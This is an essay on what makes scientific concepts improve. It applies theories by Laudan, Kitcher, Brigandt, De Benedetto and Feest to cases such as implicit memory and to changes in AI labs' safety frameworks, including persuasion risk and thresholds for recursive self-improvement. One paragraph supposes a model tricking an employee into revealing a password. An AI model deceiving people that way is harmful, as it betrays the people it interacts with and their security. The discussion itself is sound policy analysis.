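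In the mid-1980s psychologists began to call this implicit memory. They defined it by what happens in the experiments, where earlier experience improves performance on a task that doesn't require conscious recollection. This definition didn't explain the effect or settle whether people have two memory systems or one that works in two ways. But it let researchers test, for instance, whether the effect was weaker when people first heard the words and later saw them in writing.

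De Benedetto counts this as conceptual progress because the concept let psychologists design finer experiments on mismatches between the two sorts of test. But he also says the concept involved attributing those mismatches to different memory systems, which would already be the start of an explanation. The argument that the concept came before the explanation is therefore stronger for the early, more cautious definition.

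The concept of national well-being became more complicated over time. Economists long treated a country's well-being as economic growth and measured it by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services the country produces. In recent decades many have adopted a broader concept that also covers health, education, social ties and the natural environment. Measures of this broader concept include the Genuine Progress Indicator (1989) and the United Nations' Human Development Index (1990).

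A simple average shows what the broader concept adds. Suppose two countries both score 0.9 out of 1 for income, but one also scores 0.9 for health and education while the other scores 0.6 for each. Their averages are 0.9 and 0.7. The gap draws attention to a difference that researchers can then try to explain, although the averages don't explain why the second country has worse health. De Benedetto says the broader concept helped researchers explain some inequalities in the quality of life that people report.

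### What makes one concept better than another

De Benedetto tests three earlier theories on these two cases and three others. One is the Copernican revolution, in which astronomers replaced a complicated Earth-centred system with a simpler Sun-centred one. Another is the mathematical concept of a group, which nineteenth-century mathematicians defined differently in algebra, geometry and number theory before replacing these definitions with a single set of axioms. The last is the concept of an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure. Mathematicians had used algorithms for centuries but defined the concept precisely only in 1936, after which they could prove that no algorithm solves certain problems.

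Larry Laudan held that a theory makes conceptual progress if it has fewer conceptual problems than its rival, with the important ones counting for more. These problems can be internal, such as contradictions, ambiguities and circular definitions, or they can be conflicts with accepted theories, methods or beliefs. Laudan's account works well for Copernicus, whose system removed many such problems. De Benedetto says it fails for implicit memory because psychologists weren't trying to solve a conceptual problem. They gained a new way to experiment, which Laudan's theory doesn't count as conceptual progress.

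That verdict seems too harsh, and "partial success" would be fairer. When De Benedetto applies the next theory, he accepts that one could credit the new concept with clearing up an ambiguity in the word "memory", and Laudan lists ambiguity as a conceptual problem.

Philip Kitcher held that concepts improve when their boundaries come closer to natural kinds, or when scientists better specify what their terms refer to. Natural kinds are groupings that exist regardless of people's interests, such as the chemical elements. On Kitcher's account, astronomers before Copernicus sometimes used "planet" for the true planets and sometimes only for the bodies that seem to wander across the sky, and Copernican astronomy dropped the second use. The theory fails for national well-being, because economists replaced one clear measure with several partly ambiguous ones, which looks like a step backwards by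 Kitcher's standard.

Ingo Brigandt holds that scientists use each concept for some purpose, which he calls its epistemic goal, and that a new version is better if it serves that goal better. His account explains why the new concepts of implicit memory and national well-being were improvements. The goal for implicit memory was to test hypotheses about the mismatches, and the goal for national well-being was a fuller picture of how a country is doing. De Benedetto thinks the account fails for the mathematical concept of a group, because its new definition came from a general move towards abstraction and served no particular goal. A defender of Brigandt could answer that unifying scattered results is also a goal.

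De Benedetto's results, in brief:

| Case | Laudan | Kitcher | Brigandt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernican revolution | Works | Works | Works partly |
| Implicit memory | Fails | Works partly | Works |
| National well-being | Works partly | Fails | Works |
| Abstract group | Works partly | Works | Fails |
| Algorithm | Works | Works | Works partly |

**De Benedetto** concludes that no single standard covers all five cases, and proposes two. Cognitive enhancement makes a set of concepts more useful for thinking in general, which includes sorting things better and letting people draw more conclusions. Pragmatic optimisation makes the concepts serve a particular community's goals better. A change is conceptual progress if it does either. On this theory, the abstract group improved only general usefulness, national well-being improved only how well a community's goals were served, and the other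 three cases improved both.

The theory fits all five cases, but scholars already regarded each one as progress, so a theory on which every change is progress would fit them too. De Benedetto says some changes wouldn't qualify, such as saving the phlogiston theory by giving negative mass to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things released. But he doesn't examine such failures in the same detail. He also offers no measure of either kind of improvement, so two people could accept his theory and still disagree about whether a particular definition is an improvement.

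### When the thing to be explained is unclear

A critic might object that researchers can't improve a concept until they know what it is supposed to describe. The philosopher Uljana Feest has studied this problem in psychology, where people have long disputed whether the field has made much progress. In 1991 the psychologist David Lykken imagined the chemist Linus Pauling travelling back to his dissertation defence in 1925 and astonishing the examiners with later discoveries. Lykken doubted that the psychologist Paul Meehl could do the same on a trip back to 1945.

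Feest, in *Progress in Psychology*, argues that psychologists mostly study capacities, which they pick out with everyday words such as "memory", "attention" and "intelligence". Some philosophers have seen this as a weakness. Paul Churchland complained that everyday psychology explains behaviour hardly any better now than it did in Sophocles' time. Feest replies that words like "memory" name what psychologists want to explain. They don't have to explain anything themselves, and the explanation can use quite different terms.

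When psychologists begin their research, they don't fully know what they want to explain. "Memory" roughly means the ability to learn, store and retrieve information, but researchers still have to find out how long it lasts, how much it holds, what remembering feels like and which kinds of behaviour count. In *Operationism and Exploration in Psychology* (2025), Feest calls this the "epistemic blurriness" of the objects that researchers study.

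Feest doubts that brain science can settle where memory begins and ends. Brain research can show which structures help people remember, but it doesn't follow that those structures determine what should count as memory. Anatomists can also reasonably draw the boundary of a structure such as the hippocampus in more than one way. In Feest's view, psychological capacities are real, but how to divide them partly depends on people's practices and interests, which can change, and there need not be one naturally correct division.

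The same reasoning seems to apply to AI, which Feest doesn't discuss here. "Persuasion", "hacking" and "research" are everyday words for capacities that testers don't yet fully understand. Suppose researchers found that some of the same parts of a model are active when it writes a political advertisement and when it tricks an employee into revealing a password. This would be useful, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to classify both as "persuasion". A company that wants to protect elections and one that wants to prevent break-ins could reasonably divide the abilities differently.

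If nature doesn't fix the right division, it is harder to say what makes a new one better. Feest answers that good concepts keep track of their objects, even as those objects change. She also counts it as progress when researchers accumulate epistemic resources, which are the theories, instruments, experimental methods and findings they can use to develop their concepts. For example, people remember more items if they group them into chunks, and psychologists would still know this if they abandoned the concept of short-term memory.

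Feest considers the objection that, on this view, anything goes. If every addition to the toolbox is progress, then a useless test or a muddled definition is progress too. She gives several replies:

- The subject matter limits what is relevant, since a resource has to bear on what individuals can do, experience or think.
- A mistaken idea can still be useful if researchers learn from criticising it.
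- Having a resource differs from using it successfully, but nobody can use one that doesn't exist.

These replies work better for research than for safety policy. A psychologist loses little by keeping an old idea in case it proves useful. But a company that replaces a strict threshold with a lenient one could also say it has added to the field's resources, and Feest's replies give no way to show that the new threshold is worse. Feest accepts that people can often tell only in hindsight whether a development was progress.

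### Two changes to definitions of danger

The theories can be applied to two changes in company safety frameworks. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that its threshold for automated research concerned the rate of AI progress rather than researchers' productivity. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. None of these philosophers has judged either change, so the verdicts in this table are the author's own, reached by applying their theories.

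| Theory | Anthropic's clarified threshold | OpenAI's removal of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Laudan | Improvement | Mixed |
| Kitcher | Partial improvement | No improvement |
| Brigandt | Improvement | Depends on the goal |
| De Benedetto | Improvement | Unclear |

Anthropic's clarification is an improvement because it removed an ambiguity, which is a defect by almost any standard. In Laudan's terms, it left one fewer conceptual problem. Anthropic called its April changes "mostly clarificatory", but said some changes to this threshold were substantive and brought it closer to what the company had intended.

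Kitcher's theory only partly supports the change. The phrase now refers to one quantity instead of two, so the company has made its meaning more precise. But nobody has shown that a doubling corresponds to any natural boundary between ordinary and runaway progress.

On Brigandt's theory, whether the definition has improved depends on its purpose, which Anthropic describes as capturing "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that rapidly improve AI. The overall rate of progress is closer to that than individual researchers' productivity is. The answer might be different if the purpose were to let outsiders check the company's claims, because they may find a productivity survey easier to repeat. On De Benedetto's theory, there is a small gain of each kind, because people can now see that a fourfold rise in productivity doesn't imply a fourfold rise in progress,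 and the definition serves its purpose better.

The removal of persuasion is harder to judge, partly because it changed a larger concept, the set of capabilities that OpenAI thinks it must track, but left the concept of persuasion as unclear as before. Fortune (2025) reported that some people praised the new framework for its clearer risk categories while others criticised it for dropping persuasion. Both could be right, since removing an important category can make the list of risks clearer.

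By Laudan's standard, OpenAI solved one problem by making its list agree with its criteria, but created another because the list now conflicted with the view of Google DeepMind, which soon added a threshold for manipulation. The list later conflicted with OpenAI's second framework too, which covers manipulation. By Kitcher's standard, OpenAI might have made progress by splitting the category instead of dropping it, since mass political influence and tricking one employee are quite different abilities.

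Under Brigandt's theory, whether OpenAI improved its list of tracked categories by removing persuasion depends on the list's goal, and there are two reasonable candidates. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the tracked categories as established areas in which the company has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Removing persuasion improved the list if its goal is to identify such areas, but may have made it worse if its goal is to warn people about severe harm. Mowshowitz argues that harm from persuasion could be impossible to reverse, because the people who would have to stop it might have been persuaded not to. In that case, persuasion could meet OpenAI's criterion of irremediable harm after all.

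This may also be the kind of change De Benedetto finds hard to imagine, one that improves a concept in one respect and damages it in the other. A shorter list with consistent criteria is easier to think with, but it may be less useful for preventing harm. De Benedetto suggests that one might then have to weigh the gain against the loss. This could be done by measuring the size of each, much as Laudan gives more weight to important problems, but De Benedetto doesn't work out a measure.

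The theories mostly agree about the clarification because people with different goals can all want an ambiguity removed. They disagree about persuasion because whether something belongs on the list depends on what the list is for. Brigandt developed his theory for communities of scientists who largely share a goal. Companies, regulators and the public use the same words about AI for different purposes, so a definition may get better for one group and worse for another.

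### A sharper definition without a better explanation

Anthropic clarified its threshold by choosing between two meanings, which didn't require learning anything new about its models. The clearer definition is therefore no evidence that the company now better understands how AI speeds up research. Likewise, a precise number such as 50 deaths or a score of 80% can make a definition look more scientific without adding any understanding.

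Explanations can also improve without showing where a threshold should be. Anthropic's estimates from April 2026 imply that AI progress would double only if researchers became roughly 40 times as productive. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the formula is approximately

rate of progress = productivity^0.19

where both are multiples of their values without AI. It implies these figures:

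| Rate of progress | Productivity needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 9 times |
| 2 times | about 40 times |
| 3 times | about 350 times |

Suppose researchers confirmed the formula and correctly explained it as the result of a shortage of computing power for experiments. By Dellsén's standard this would be progress, because they could also predict what would happen if computing power became cheaper. But the formula wouldn't show whether a company should start its precautions at 1.5, 2 or 3 times the normal rate. That depends on how harmful faster progress would be, how long the precautions take to prepare and how much risk people will accept.

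### Do good concepts need good theories?

Some would reply that these examples make the separation look too easy, because in serious science good concepts come only with good theories. Brigandt (2005), in *An Alternative to Kitcher's Theory of Conceptual Progress*, makes a weaker claim that could support this objection. He criticises Kitcher for treating conceptual and explanatory progress as unrelated, and argues that explanations often improve because better concepts become available. Darwin's concept of natural selection, for example, let biologists explain facts they couldn't before. Brigandt also regards the change from the classical to the molecular concept of the gene as progress because the new concept supports explanations that the old one couldn't.

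A theory of runaway AI progress could improve Anthropic's threshold in this way. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads to another that is *r* times as large. If the first has size 1 and *r* is less than 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

The improvements add up to 2 if *r* is 0.5 and to 10 if *r* is 0.9, but the total has no limit if *r* is 1 or more. If a correct theory showed that AI research works like this and how to estimate *r*, it would reveal a boundary at 1 that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. "Double the rate of progress" would then look like a rough substitute for that boundary. A company would still have to decide how far below 1 to act, but it would be choosing a safety margin around a real boundary.

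This supports Brigandt's view that concepts and explanations often improve together, but it doesn't show that they always do. The early definition of implicit memory was useful before psychologists agreed on an explanation, and mathematicians had to define "algorithm" precisely before they could develop a theory of what algorithms can't do.

A defender of the stronger view could also reply that people call the concept of implicit memory progress because the research it led to turned out well. If the experiments had led nowhere, historians might now call the concept a mistake, so on this view its value depended on later theories. Later research also exposed weaknesses in this family of concepts. Reber (2013) points out that defining implicit learning as learning outside awareness requires a precise definition of consciousness. Such definitions are even harder to apply because memory systems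 work in parallel.

The reply confuses whether a concept is better with whether anyone knows it is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes real progress from what seems to be progress on the available evidence. Psychologists in 1985 could have had a better concept without being able to prove it. But the reply does show that a new concept needs later results to confirm its value, unless it only removes a contradiction or an ambiguity.

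Psychologists could wait for those results without losing much, but a safety framework is supposed to work before the harm occurs. If models become able to persuade people in ways that nobody can reverse, researchers may then understand persuasion well enough to show that OpenAI should have kept the category, but it would be too late for the framework to provide a warning.
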